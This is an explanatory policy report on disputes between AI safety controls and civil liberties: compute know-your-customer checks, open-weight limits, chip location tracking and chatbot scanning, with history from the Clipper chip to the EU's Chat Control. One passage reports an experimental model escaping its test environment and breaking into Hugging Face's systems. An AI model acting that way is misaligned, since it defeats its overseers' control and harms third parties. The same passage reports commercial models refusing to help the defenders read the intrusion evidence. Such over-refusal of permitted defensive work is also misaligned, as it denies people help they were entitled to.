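# AI safety proposals and civil liberties: disputes over identity checks, open model weights, chip tracking and chat scanning

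## The four disputes and the people in them

AI models that write software, answer scientific questions and carry out tasks on a computer are useful to almost everyone, including people who want to break into a network or plan an attack. Researchers, campaigners and officials who fear the gravest misuses have proposed four kinds of control: checking who buys and uses the technology, limiting the publication of powerful models, verifying where AI chips are, and scanning what people write to chatbots. Organisations that defend privacy and free expression online oppose many of these proposals because they see them as surveillance, limits on speech, or ineffective. People on both sides of the argument over AI chips still cite the failure of the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 as an encryption device with built-in access for law enforcement.

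Identity checks come in two forms. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government require companies that supply computing power for training and running AI models to adopt know-your-customer (KYC) schemes. Under such schemes, which come from banking, a company establishes who a client is before serving them. Other proposals would require ordinary users to show an identity document or prove their age before using a chatbot. The checks are meant to stop people from using powerful AI to do serious harm anonymously or under a false name and, in the case of age checks, to keep children from using some products.

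The liberty at stake is anonymity. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American nonprofit, Alajaji and Jue (2026) argue in *Age Verification is a Privacy Nightmare* that laws meant to keep young people off parts of the internet create a privacy and security problem for everyone. Adults have to prove their age too. *The Youth AI Privacy Act's Privacy Paradox* (Daly, 2026) also raises a privacy objection to that US Senate bill, arguing that it would require more data collection.

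Limits on open weights concern the publication of a model's weights, which are the numbers it acquires in training. Anyone with the file and a powerful enough computer can run the model, and some developers put their weights online for anyone to download. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the developer then loses control, so nobody can recall a model that turns out to help people build weapons. A limit would prevent that kind of release, but it would also restrict what people may publish and what they may run on their own computers. It is uncertain whether the US Constitution protects publishing weights. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether weights are speech, and argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections regardless.

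Location checks would show whether an exported AI chip is still in a permitted country. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers evade the restrictions. The Chip Security Act, a US bill, is the best-known attempt to make location checks compulsory. Supporters want to keep a hostile state from using American chips for weapons and repression. Opponents see the checks as a threat to owners' control of their machines, and worry that chips that report their location might later report other information too.

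Chat scanning here means automatically analyzing people's private conversations with a chatbot to find dangerous content. It is meant to catch someone who discusses an attack with a chatbot before carrying it out, and demand for it grew after the 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. EFF holds that people expect these conversations to be private, and that AI companies should resist unlawful bulk requests for them and insist on a warrant.

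### Who takes part

The AI laboratories, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, must follow whatever rules emerge and also lobby over them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to place security requirements on developers, the services that host models, the businesses that deploy them, and users.

Several of the groups that press for controls have backgrounds in national security as much as in AI. CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, campaigns for chip location checks. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, has studied chip smuggling. RAND, a research institution that has long worked for the US government, has contributed technical designs more than campaigns. For example, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how states could check one another's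 compliance with rules on large AI systems.

The digital-rights organisations are on the other side. EFF dates from 1990. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) litigates over all kinds of constitutional rights. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) work on technology policy in Washington, and European Digital Rights (EDRi) is a network of European groups. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, often argues alongside them. Funding matters because corporations lobby heavily in this field. EFF has more than 30,000 dues-paying members and gets less than five percent of its funding from corporate sponsors, according to Guariglia (2026), *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D*, testimony to a congressional subcommittee.

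Chipmakers are involved because the location rules would apply to them, above all to Nvidia. Governments write the controls, but they are also the party that rights groups fear most. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators want a duty of care for AI firms and a power to block releases, in a draft that would also override state AI laws. Guariglia told Congress that the Pentagon had demanded Anthropic's technology for all purposes, including mass surveillance of Americans. People used to be protected from surveillance partly because following one person took a great deal of work. AI removes much of that work. A language model could infer that someone belongs to a particular mosque from their website visits, social media activity and phone location during services. On this view, any new store of names, documents or conversations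 is a risk, whatever the reason for collecting it.

In its position statement on AI, EFF argues that because these technologies are general-purpose tools, regulation should focus on who uses them, in which products and how. EFF would rely first on existing law and public pressure, and wants any new rules to address an actual problem. If AI makes privacy violations worse, EFF calls for a privacy law that covers all corporate surveillance and an end to the loophole that lets government agencies buy personal data from brokers. It also wants a competitive market in which today's giants cannot block newcomers.

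EFF had drawn sharper conclusions from the same outlook in an earlier paper. *Framework for Legislating on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) rejected the idea that avoiding catastrophe requires AI regulation. It called caps on computing power nearly impossible to enforce, predicted that a licensing commission would leave AI development to the largest companies, and found "no inherent danger to open source AI". The last claim is the easiest to challenge, because the danger an open model adds depends on what the model can do, and a judgement from 2023 is weak evidence about the models of 2026. The reasoning behind EFF's position has held up better. *Smart AI Policy Means Examining Its Real Harms and Benefits* (2026) cites encryption as a precedent, since regulators who think only of the criminals using it can do enormous damage to dissidents who also need it to hide.

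### Divisions within each camp

Not everyone who worries about catastrophe wants closed models, and not everyone who worries about surveillance opposes all regulation. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report motivated by safety concerns, favours openness for advanced models where the risks are manageable, with public investment in the capacity to monitor misuse and respond to it. At RAND, Sytsma (2026) makes an argument in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* that critics of controls could also use. Once one laboratory has demonstrated a capability, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall, more actors find it worth acquiring, and the burden of enforcement grows. Export controls and rules on cloud access therefore delay the spread of a capability but do not contain it permanently. Sytsma would use the delay to build defences and to control the other things an attacker needs to turn an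 AI capability into a harm.

Rights groups want a good deal of AI regulation. EFF supports rules for automated decisions in employment, housing and criminal justice, and opposes a complete federal override of state AI laws. The camps are sometimes allies. When the US government retaliated against Anthropic in the dispute over military use, EFF argued that the government must not force companies to take part in AI-powered surveillance. A federal court granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction on March 24, 2026. The political right is also divided. *China has become an excuse to crack down on AI freedom* (2026), from the libertarian magazine Reason, attacks a coalition of "foreign policy hawks and safety activists" over open weights, while *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, defends chip location checks as compatible with privacy.

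Industry uses the language of both camps, and not always for the reasons it gives. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues against built-in controls that could disable a chip remotely, citing the Clipper chip and the importance of the user's knowledge and consent. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that chip companies profit from every sale, wherever the chip ends up, and that Nvidia already promotes extensive monitoring of power use and temperature to its customers. The Heritage Foundation adds that Nvidia offers an opt-in location service. Opting in is a real difference, but these facts make it hard to read the company's objection as only about privacy.

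Some companies also have a commercial interest in restricting open weights, since a company that sells access to closed models gains if free competitors disappear. In July 2026 Nvidia organised an open letter defending open weights; OpenAI and Google signed only after their absence had become news, and Anthropic, which has released no open-weight model, did not sign, as Masnick (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*. Anthropic says that it opposes a ban, but Masnick thinks that its preferred conditions would amount to one in practice. Commercial interests are a reason to check these companies' arguments carefully, but they do not show that the arguments are wrong.

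### The technical terms

Most people reach a model through its developer's servers. The prompt travels to a data centre, the model produces an answer there, and the answer comes back. Programs do the same through an application programming interface (API), a channel for automated requests. The company can refuse a request, keep a record of it, ask for identification or close the account. Someone who runs downloaded weights faces none of this, because the prompt never leaves the machine and no company stands in between. (The largest open models need specialised hardware, so running one "at home" often means on an organisation's own servers.)

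An incident in 2026 shows how the difference can matter. During an internal security test at OpenAI, an experimental model escaped its test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Hugging Face's security team contained the intrusion and then wanted an AI model to help read the evidence. According to OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs*, the leading models available through commercial APIs would not do this. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) reports that the team instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own infrastructure. AI companies could address this problem by giving verified defenders wider access, but that requires identity checks, which are the subject of another of the four disputes.

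The refusal was a false positive, in which a safeguard against attackers stopped a defender. Many such safeguards rely on classifiers, programs (often AI models) that score how likely each item is to belong to a category, such as instructions for an attack. The operator chooses a threshold and acts on everything that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more real cases but also more innocent ones.

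This problem is worse when dangerous conversations are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 conversations in a million are truly dangerous, and that a classifier catches nine of them while wrongly flagging one innocent conversation in a thousand. It will flag about 1,009 conversations, of which about 1,000 are innocent. More than 99 percent of its alarms will be false, even though it correctly clears 99.9 percent of innocent conversations.

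With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys to a message, so the company that carries it sees only scrambled data. This method is poorly suited to chatbots, because the company's model is the recipient and needs a readable prompt.

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing anything else. A public office could issue a digitally signed record of a person's date of birth, and the person's phone could then prove to a website that it holds such a record and that the date is at least 18 years ago. The website would not learn the person's name or birthday. Somebody still has to issue the record, so the method does not help people without identity papers.

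A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer that the hardware seals off so that the machine's operator cannot read what happens inside. The chip can also sign a statement identifying the software running there, which lets outsiders check that it is the software they expect. This is called remote attestation. CAIS Action Fund notes that modern AI chips already have this ability. A company could in principle process a prompt in a TEE without being able to read it, though the user must then trust the chip's manufacturer.

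### Facts, values and the burden of proof

Some of these disagreements are empirical, meaning that a specific measurement would change one side's position. Others are about values, and a side would hold its position whatever the measurement showed.

How many AI chips are smuggled into China is an empirical question. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) uses a probabilistic model to extrapolate from known cases. It estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said on a visit to Taiwan that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* contrasts his statement with reports of open sales in a Shenzhen market. A reliable count near the median would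 refute the argument that there is nothing to detect, while a count near the bottom of the range would weaken the case for urgency. The best way to get that count is through location checks, which CNAS recommends partly for that reason, but those checks are the measure in dispute.

EFF says police should need a warrant to read someone's chatbot conversations. Whether they should is a question of values, because a warrant requirement determines who may authorise a search, and even a perfectly accurate classifier would not settle who that should be.

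One case is mixed, because the sides agree on the facts but disagree about who must carry the burden of proof. Nobody denies the breach at Hugging Face, which OpenAI has described in its own policy proposals. Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly (2026), in *EFF to Lawmakers*, accept that such incidents may justify new law, but want it to address "immediate, demonstrated risks". McKinney and Python (2026), in *EFF’s AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework*, blame the recent breaches on companies that neglected basic precautions, including adequate monitoring during tests. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, treats the disclosures about dangerous model behaviour as a string of near misses and argues that the country cannot wait until people are harmed. It would sort models into hazard levels, as regulators do with nuclear facilities, and put independent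 examiners inside the companies.

EFF holds that anyone who wants a restriction must first point to the harm, while the framework holds that the developer of a hazardous model must first have safeguards in place. More evidence would narrow this disagreement for harms that happen in small increments, such as network intrusions. It would help much less with a harm such as an engineered pandemic, where the demonstration EFF requires might be the catastrophe itself. But a rule that can be imposed without demonstrating harm has no obvious limit, and from the first day it harms the people whose identities and conversations it exposes.

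## Encryption and message scanning: the arguments that came first, 1993 to 2026

In the 1990s, governments and their critics fought over the same burden of proof in a dispute about telephones. In 1992 the American telephone company AT&T announced a device that would encrypt ordinary calls. The FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA) expected criminals to buy it and feared that even court-approved wiretaps would then pick up only noise. On April 16, 1993, the White House offered a substitute, the Clipper chip, designed by the NSA. It encrypted calls more strongly than the usual commercial method of the day but gave the police a way to decrypt them. AT&T agreed to build it into its phones.

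### The Clipper chip

The chip relied on key escrow, in which a third party holds a spare key. Every chip left the factory with a serial number and its own permanent secret key. The government split each permanent key into two parts, each useless without the other, and planned to keep one at a federal standards agency and the other at the Treasury.

When two people began a call, their phones set up a new key for that conversation. Before any speech, the chip sent a block of data containing the conversation's key, encrypted with the chip's permanent key, along with the chip's serial number and a checksum, a short number the receiving chip used to check that the block was properly formed. Investigators with legal authority would record the call, read the serial number, obtain the two parts of the permanent key and decrypt the conversation. Officials argued that this gave them no new power,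 since they could already tap a phone with a court order and only wanted to keep that ability.

Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's laboratories, tested the design and published the result in 1994 as *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*. Each encrypted transmission carried a block of data that police needed to recover the key, and users had to include it only because the receiving chip would not work without a valid one. But the block's checksum had only 16 bits, or 65,536 possible values, so a user could generate false blocks until one passed. The user would then have the NSA's strong encryption, and investigators could not use the false block to recover the key.

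The flaw Blaze discovered let users shut the police out, but it did not help anyone eavesdrop on a stranger. It therefore doesn't prove that a back door for the police lets criminals in too, though people often cite it as proof.

The chip failed mainly because hardly anyone outside the government wanted it. The NSA kept the encryption method secret, so independent cryptographers could not check it properly. Foreign customers had no reason to buy a phone whose keys the US government held. Use of the chip was voluntary, and free encryption software without escrow, such as Philip Zimmermann's PGP, was already circulating. By 1996 the programme had effectively ended. The following year Hal Abelson and ten other computer scientists, including Blaze, argued in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* that any central store of keys would be expensive to run and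 an extremely valuable target for thieves.

### Export controls and code as speech

The government also used export controls to restrict encryption. American law classed strong encryption software as a munition, so sending it abroad required a licence, and posting it online counted as sending it abroad. In 1994 the State Department let the engineer Philip Karn export a printed book of encryption source code but refused him a licence to export the same code on a disk.

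Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written, along with a paper explaining it. He sued in 1995 with EFF's help. A federal district court ruled in 1996 that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the result by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely to one another. It therefore found that the licensing scheme was a prior restraint, a requirement to get an official's permission before speaking, and that it lacked the safeguards the Constitution requires, including firm deadlines and court review.

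*Bernstein* binds no court, although advocates frequently cite it as settled law. The full Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, but never reheard it because the government rewrote the rules in January 2000 and largely freed published source code from licensing. The panel had also limited its ruling. It said that it was not holding all software to be expressive, and it did not rule on object code, the form that a machine executes.

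The Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, set a firmer precedent in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). It held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it also said that national security could outweigh that protection, and it sent the case back without striking the rules down. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, the Second Circuit in New York accepted that code is speech but still upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban was aimed at what the program did. A government must therefore justify restricting code, but courts may accept its justification. It is harder to argue that model weights are protected speech, since nobody reads them to learn an idea.

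### Matching images, and the American duty to report

Once strong encryption was legal and common, the argument moved from encryption keys to scanning. In 2009 Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid produced PhotoDNA, a program that converts a picture into a string of numbers called a hash. An online service can compare the hash of every uploaded picture with a list of hashes from known child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Resizing a picture barely changes its hash, so resized copies still match.

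Under US law, a company that learns of apparent CSAM on its service must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that passes reports to police around the world. The same law expressly imposes no duty to look for CSAM, so large-scale scanning in the US depends on companies choosing to do it. The law leaves this choice to companies for a constitutional reason. If the government required the search, the company would arguably be acting as an agent of the police, and the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches without a warrant, would apply. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), a federal appeals court held that NCMEC itself counts as a government body or its agent for this purpose.

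### Apple's plan of 2021

End-to-end encryption prevents a company from doing this kind of matching on its servers, so client-side scanning does the comparison on the user's device. Apple announced a version on August 5, 2021, and it remains the most careful design any large company has proposed.

Apple would have put a disguised list of hashes on every iPhone. To prevent any one government from adding unrelated images, it would have used only hashes supplied by child-safety organisations in at least two countries. The phone would compute a hash of each photo being uploaded to iCloud, Apple's online storage, and attach an encrypted voucher recording whether the photo matched. The phone's owner could not read the vouchers, and Apple could decrypt the matching ones only after an account had collected about 30 matches. An employee would then look at low-resolution copies of the photos and, if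 they showed abuse, close the account and report it to NCMEC.

The threshold is the main protection against accidental flags. Suppose, with an invented figure, that one innocent photo in a million matches by chance. Someone with 10,000 photos would have about a 1% chance of even one false match, and practically no chance of reaching 30. Apple put the risk of wrongly flagging an account at under one in a trillion per year. That calculation assumes that errors happen independently and that nobody is causing them on purpose. Within two weeks, outsiders had found the hashing program inside Apple's existing software and made a picture with the same hash as an unrelated one. Apple replied that the final version would differ and that a second, secret hash on its servers would catch such forgeries.

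EFF argued that even if the system made no errors, a carefully documented and narrow back door would still be a back door, and that a government could demand a longer list. Apple promised to refuse such demands. More than 90 civil-society groups asked it to drop the plan, and on September 3 Apple postponed it.

*Bugs in Our Pockets*, which Abelson and thirteen other security researchers published that October, set out the technical case against such scanning. A phone's owner cannot see what is on a disguised list or tell when it changes. Apple's software limited scanning to photos bound for iCloud, but an update or a court order could remove that limit. Scanning also adds a privileged program to every phone, which attackers can study to learn how to alter illegal images until they no longer match and how to plant innocent-looking ones that do. *歐盟 Chat Control 協商裡的加密與自願掃描範圍* (2026), a Chinese-language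 guide to the European dispute, summarizes the paper's conclusion that such scanning amounts to bulk interception spread across everybody's devices.

Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, two senior technical officials in British intelligence, disagreed in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (2022). They thought engineers could reduce most of these risks, for example by having several child-protection groups publicly vouch for the list, and saw no reason in principle why on-device scanning could not be safe. No one has tested either view on a working system. Apple abandoned its plan in December 2022. The following year, it told a child-safety group that scanning private files would give data thieves new openings and could lead to demands for other searches. Abuse survivors sued Apple in 2024 for not going ahead with the plan.

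### The European proposal, 2022 to 2026

At the end of 2020, the EU's rules on the confidentiality of communications began to cover messaging apps, which made voluntary scanning unlawful unless legislators created an exception. They did so in July 2021 with a temporary regulation, which opponents call Chat Control 1.0, and extended it in 2024.

On May 11, 2022, the European Commission proposed a permanent law that went much further. It would have let authorities order a service to search for known images, new images and grooming, meaning an adult's attempts to draw a child into sexual contact. The orders could cover encrypted services, which would have had to scan messages on the user's device. Opponents called the proposal "chat control". Parliament settled its position on November 22, 2023, but the Council, which represents the member states, did so only on November 26, 2025, according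 to *Regulation EU 2021 1232 Consolidated Proposed Changes* (2026), a text of the Commission's later request for another extension. Both rejected the scanning of encrypted messages, according to *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026), an article in the German outlet netzpolitik.org.

The Council and Parliament still disagree about whether scanning should be voluntary or compulsory. The Council wants to permanently allow companies to scan all their users' unencrypted messages. Parliament wants compulsory orders, but only against particular suspects, with a judge's approval and for known material. Although it is more worried about surveillance, Parliament prefers compulsion because an order has a named target and a judge can refuse it, while a company's voluntary scan covers everyone.

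In March 2026 Parliament rejected automated assessment of unknown material by a single vote, according to an update to Tsai's 2025 blog post *EU Council Approves New "Chat Control" Mandate*. The temporary exception, which the EU had adopted as a stopgap in 2021, lapsed in early April. Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, used a procedural manoeuvre to revive it that summer. The revived regulation lasts until April 3, 2028 and expressly excludes end-to-end encrypted communications, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026).

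Negotiators from the three institutions met for the sixth time on September 29, 2026 and reached no agreement on private chats. Alexandersson's *Chat Control 2* (2026) summarizes the Council's note, in which the presidency says it has no mandate to accept Parliament's targeted orders for private messages. Some governments might accept safeguards on voluntary scanning, such as planning each search in advance, later review, and focusing on parts of a service. But the presidency insisted that no safeguard may prevent or delay the scanning.

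A German diplomatic cable of November 18 shows how widely the governments disagree. At least nine want companies to be free to search for known images, new images and grooming, while others would allow searches only for known material. France and Hungary treat grooming as a red line, and France regards giving up encrypted messages as a concession it has already made.

That concession may not be secure. Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, reports that Ireland, which holds the Council presidency, proposed removing the explicit protection of encrypted communications from the clause on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warns that this could let companies scan on the device. Deleting the protection would leave the decision to companies without requiring them to scan, and Apple's experience suggests that few would volunteer. Patrick Breyer, a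 former member of the European Parliament and a leading opponent, reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (2026) that nearly 600 scientists urged the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning on December 1, the day before member states' ambassadors met to discuss the negotiating mandate. As of December 5 there was no agreement, and the next negotiation is on December 8.

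### What the error figures measure

Both sides quote error rates, but the rates often measure different things. The main official source is the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), which covers the five companies that reported on their voluntary scanning in 2023 and 2024.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | What the percentage measures |
|---|---|---|---|
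| Google | 1.14% (18 of 1,576) | 0.54% (10 of 1,834) | Share of automatic hash matches that human reviewers rejected |
| Meta | 0.32% (11,600 of 3.6 million) | 0.12% (1,800 of 1.5 million) | Share of items acted on that Meta restored after appeals |
| Yubo | 20% | 13% | Share of automatic flags, for new images and grooming, on which moderators took no action |
| LinkedIn | 0% (0 of 0) | 0% (0 of 0) | Share of appeals that succeeded |
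| Microsoft | none | none | Too little data to calculate, according to Microsoft |

Google's figure is the closest to an ordinary error rate for known images, although it is based on fewer than 2,000 items a year. Meta's is a minimum because it counts a mistake only if the user appealed and won, which leaves out anyone too embarrassed or discouraged to appeal. Meta restored about 4.6 percent of the items that users appealed in 2023. Yubo, a social app popular with teenagers, uses software that judges unfamiliar pictures or conversations instead of looking up a hash. Even after an improvement, about one in eight of its flags led to no action.

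The Commission also cites an estimate that PhotoDNA makes no more than one false match in 50 billion. This is the chance that an innocent picture matches the list, while Google's percentage is the share of alarms that were wrong, so the two cannot be compared directly. Microsoft processed about ten billion items a year, so at the estimated rate it should see an accidental match roughly once in five years, yet it reversed decisions on 34 items. Accidental matches are therefore probably not the main source of error. Errors can also occur because the list contains a picture that does not belong there or because a reviewer misjudges one. The Commission did not learn why companies reinstated content.

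In one place the Commission itself confuses precision with the false positive rate. It cites a classifier with 99 percent precision, "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate". Precision of 99 percent means that one alarm in a hundred is wrong. Calculating the false positive rate also requires knowing how rare the illegal pictures are and what share of them the classifier catches.

The figures that opponents quote most come from the German police. The Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) received 205,728 reports from NCMEC in 2024, of which 106,353 concerned something criminal under German law, according to the *Bundeslagebild Sexualdelikte gegen Kinder und Jugendliche 2024* (2025), a joint statement by the interior ministry, the BKA and the federal commissioner on child abuse. Almost half were therefore useless for prosecution. The proportion was similar in 2023, when 89,336 of about 180,000 reports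 were relevant, according to a Bundestag paper (2025).

The 48 percent figure measures how often an innocent person's file, perhaps an intimate one, reaches a police agency, which is a concern for the critics. It is not an error rate for scanning, because NCMEC's reports also come from public posts and users' complaints, and a picture that breaks a platform's rules or American law can be legal in Germany. According to heise online's *Sexual abuse*, the BKA's president said that the agency forwarded cases to state authorities about 16,000 times out of that year's reports. One case may combine many reports, so the rest were not necessarily worthless.

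The number of children the scanning protects is even harder to establish. The Commission says that authorities identified thousands of children in the period, but Germany's figure, more than 19,000 a year, includes victims in cases that had nothing to do with the internet. Austria counted only children whom police identified from NCMEC reports, and found six in 2024, out of some 18,000 reports. That count is too narrow to measure the benefit, because a report can lead to an offender whose victims never appear in a picture. The Commission concluded that the data are "insufficient to provide a definitive answer" on whether the temporary rule is proportionate, but also that nothing indicates it is disproportionate. Breyer, in *Chat control evaluation report*, objects that this is no basis for making an exception to a fundamental right permanent. The objection is fair, because the Commission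 had four years to collect the figures and a legal duty to do so.

### What the child-protection organisations and the rights groups want

Child-protection organisations argue that the privacy of the children in abuse images is also at stake. Every copy in circulation exposes them again, sometimes decades after the abuse. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such images, argued in November 2025 that matching known images works, is already in use and respects privacy. The matching compares hashes of images, so it does not read anyone's words, and it reveals nothing about the owner of a picture that has no match.

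They also argue that known images are only part of the problem. A new image may show a child who is still being abused, and detecting grooming could stop abuse before it starts. Eurochild, a network of children's organisations, has backed a permanent legal basis that covers known images, new images and grooming. NCMEC's grooming reports concerning the EU rose from 7,691 in 2022 to 106,069 in 2024, although a 2024 American law that made such reports compulsory may explain part of the rise. Its reports involving generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024. Newly generated images are not on any list of known material, so a law limited to that material will miss more as generative AI spreads.

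The organisations can also point to what happened when scanning stopped. After the EU's confidentiality rules took effect in December 2020, Facebook switched off its scanning in Europe, and NCMEC's reports concerning the EU fell by 58 percent in 18 weeks. Reports from chat, messaging and email services about EU users also fell, from about 832,000 in 2023 to 344,000 in 2024, while those from social media and gaming platforms rose slightly. NCMEC attributes part of this later fall to encryption, but it also began letting platforms bundle related reports that year, which lowered the count. The BDK, a German detectives' union, says the decisive leads come from these private channels. On this evidence, scanning produces leads that investigators would not otherwise have, but it is not known how many of them stop an offender.

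EDRi and EFF object to searching people whom nobody suspects, though they do not dispute that the crime is grave. EDRi compares general scanning to opening every letter in the post, and holds that it violates the essence of the right to private communication however good the software becomes. Stefan von Raumer, president of the German Bar Association, says in Reuter's account that mass surveillance does not become lawful just because companies do it voluntarily. The Bar Association would require concrete suspicion, a judge's order and a named target, and would limit searches to known material. It also wants lawyers' communications with clients protected.

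The groups worry about the harm a false alarm can do to a person. In 2022 Kashmir Hill of The New York Times reported on a father in San Francisco who had photographed his young son's infected groin for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures, and Google closed the father's account and reported him. The police cleared him, but Google did not restore the account, which held years of email and family photographs. The error came from a classifier that looks for new abuse images. Matching against a list of known images could not have caused it, because the father's photographs were new. EFF also points out that encryption protects children, including those who seek help against a violent parent. Instead of scanning, EDRi asks for more investigators, better-funded hotlines, prevention, and apps that make it hard for strangers to contact children.

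Better data could settle part of this dispute. If companies reported errors separately for known images, new images and grooming, and police recorded which leads ended in an arrest or a rescue, legislators would know what each extension of scanning achieves. Many supporters of wide scanning might give up on grooming detection if it found little. EDRi would still demand individual suspicion, whatever the data showed.

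### Three arguments and their record

Critics of the later AI proposals reuse three arguments from these disputes: access built for one purpose will be used for other purposes, a weakness created for one party can be exploited by anyone, and determined offenders will go elsewhere. Each argument now has some supporting evidence, though its quality varies.

A British case clearly shows how access can spread to new purposes. In 2004 the telecom company BT built a system called Cleanfeed to block websites with child abuse images. In 2011 the High Court ordered BT to use it against a site that distributed pirated films, partly because the technology was already in place. Hash matching also spread to a new purpose. From 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube shared a database of hashes for terrorist material. Balkan Insight reported in 2023 that Europol, the EU's police agency, had suggested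 to the Commission that other areas of crime would benefit from detection too. But legislators can also narrow a power. Parliament and Council both cut back the Commission's 2022 plan, which covers less after four years of lobbying in both directions than it did at the start. The British example shows that existing technology makes the next use cheaper and easier for a court to order, but not that a next use always follows.

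Breaches at phone companies support the claim about shared weaknesses. In 2004 and 2005 somebody switched on the wiretapping functions in Vodafone's Greek network and listened to about a hundred phones, including the prime minister's, as Vassilis Prevelakis and Diomidis Spinellis describe in *The Athens Affair* (2007). In October 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that hackers working for China had broken into American telephone companies and may have reached the systems that handle court-ordered wiretaps. Two months later US officials were advising people to use encrypted messaging. These cases are strong evidence about systems that can hand over the content of calls, but weaker evidence about a design like Apple's, which gave nobody a key, and weaker still about a measure that reveals only where a chip is.

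The prediction that offenders will move to other services is partly right. Organised criminals did buy special encrypted phones, and EncroChat, one such service, had about 60,000 users when French police broke into it in 2020. Yet many people stay on services that scan. Companies have openly matched images since 2009, and Meta still found 1.5 million illegal items from EU users in 2024. The people who stay may not be the ones investigators most want, however. When Facebook examined 150 accounts it had reported to NCMEC, it judged that more than three quarters had shared the material without malicious intent, for example out of outrage or as a tasteless joke. The German authorities likewise say that many people who share such files do not realise that it may be a crime. Scanning a popular service catches many careless or ignorant people, along with some dangerous people who are also careless.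 Nobody has measured what share of the most dangerous offenders it misses, and that share cannot be estimated from the reports alone, because they cover only people who stayed.

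## Identity checks for buyers of computing power, 2023 to 2026

The American export controls on AI chips, which date from October 2022, stopped Chinese companies from buying the chips but not from renting them over the internet, and American cloud companies had no duty to find out who was renting. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim proposed that cloud companies check their customers' identities. They thought a complete ban on Chinese customers would take business away from American companies and push China to build its own supply. Their scheme would also cover American customers, so that the government could learn of a dangerous model being trained in the United States.

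### A check on the largest customers

Cloud companies rent out AI chips by the hour. They can work out roughly how many operations (single additions or multiplications) a customer has used from the type of chip and the hours billed. Egan and Heim would set the threshold for an identity check at the number of operations used to train the leading models of 2023, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, whose training cost an estimated $50 million. Only a handful of models had reached that threshold. The cloud company would keep a running total for each large customer, issue warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, and cut off any customer who reached it without passing the check.

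To pass the check, the customer would supply proof of incorporation and lists of its directors and board. It would also give the date and place of birth, nationality, home address and government identity number of key staff and of anyone who controls the company or owns at least a quarter of it. Finally, it would describe in general terms what the computing is for.

The cloud company would keep these records and report a customer to the government only if the customer fitted a "high-risk" profile. Grounds for reporting could include a name on a sanctions list, money from an unclear source, a request for far more computing than the best current models need, or strong links to a "country of concern". The last is the most troubling for civil liberties, because a director's post at a research institute in such a country could help to trigger a report.

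The scheme does not require the cloud company to look at a customer's code or data, which is a considerable advantage over message scanning. As a result, the company has to rely on the customer's own account of what they are doing, apart from hints such as how the chips are networked. Egan and Heim conceded that the scheme would also miss some small, specialised models that already raised concerns about chemical and biological weapons, and that a customer could evade it by splitting a large project among several accounts or cloud companies.

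### What 10^26 operations cost

President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 required developers to tell the government about any model trained using more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA.

Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of the time, can perform about 10^15 operations per second. A training run might achieve 40 percent of that, or 4 × 10^14. At that rate, one chip would need 2.5 × 10^11 seconds, or about 69 million hours, to perform 10^26 operations. The table assumes a rent of $2 per chip-hour.

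| Operations | Chip-hours | Time on 30,000 chips | Rent | Where the line appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 69 million | 96 days | $139 million | Biden's order, for most models |
| 10^25 | 6.9 million | 10 days | $14 million | The EU's AI Act |
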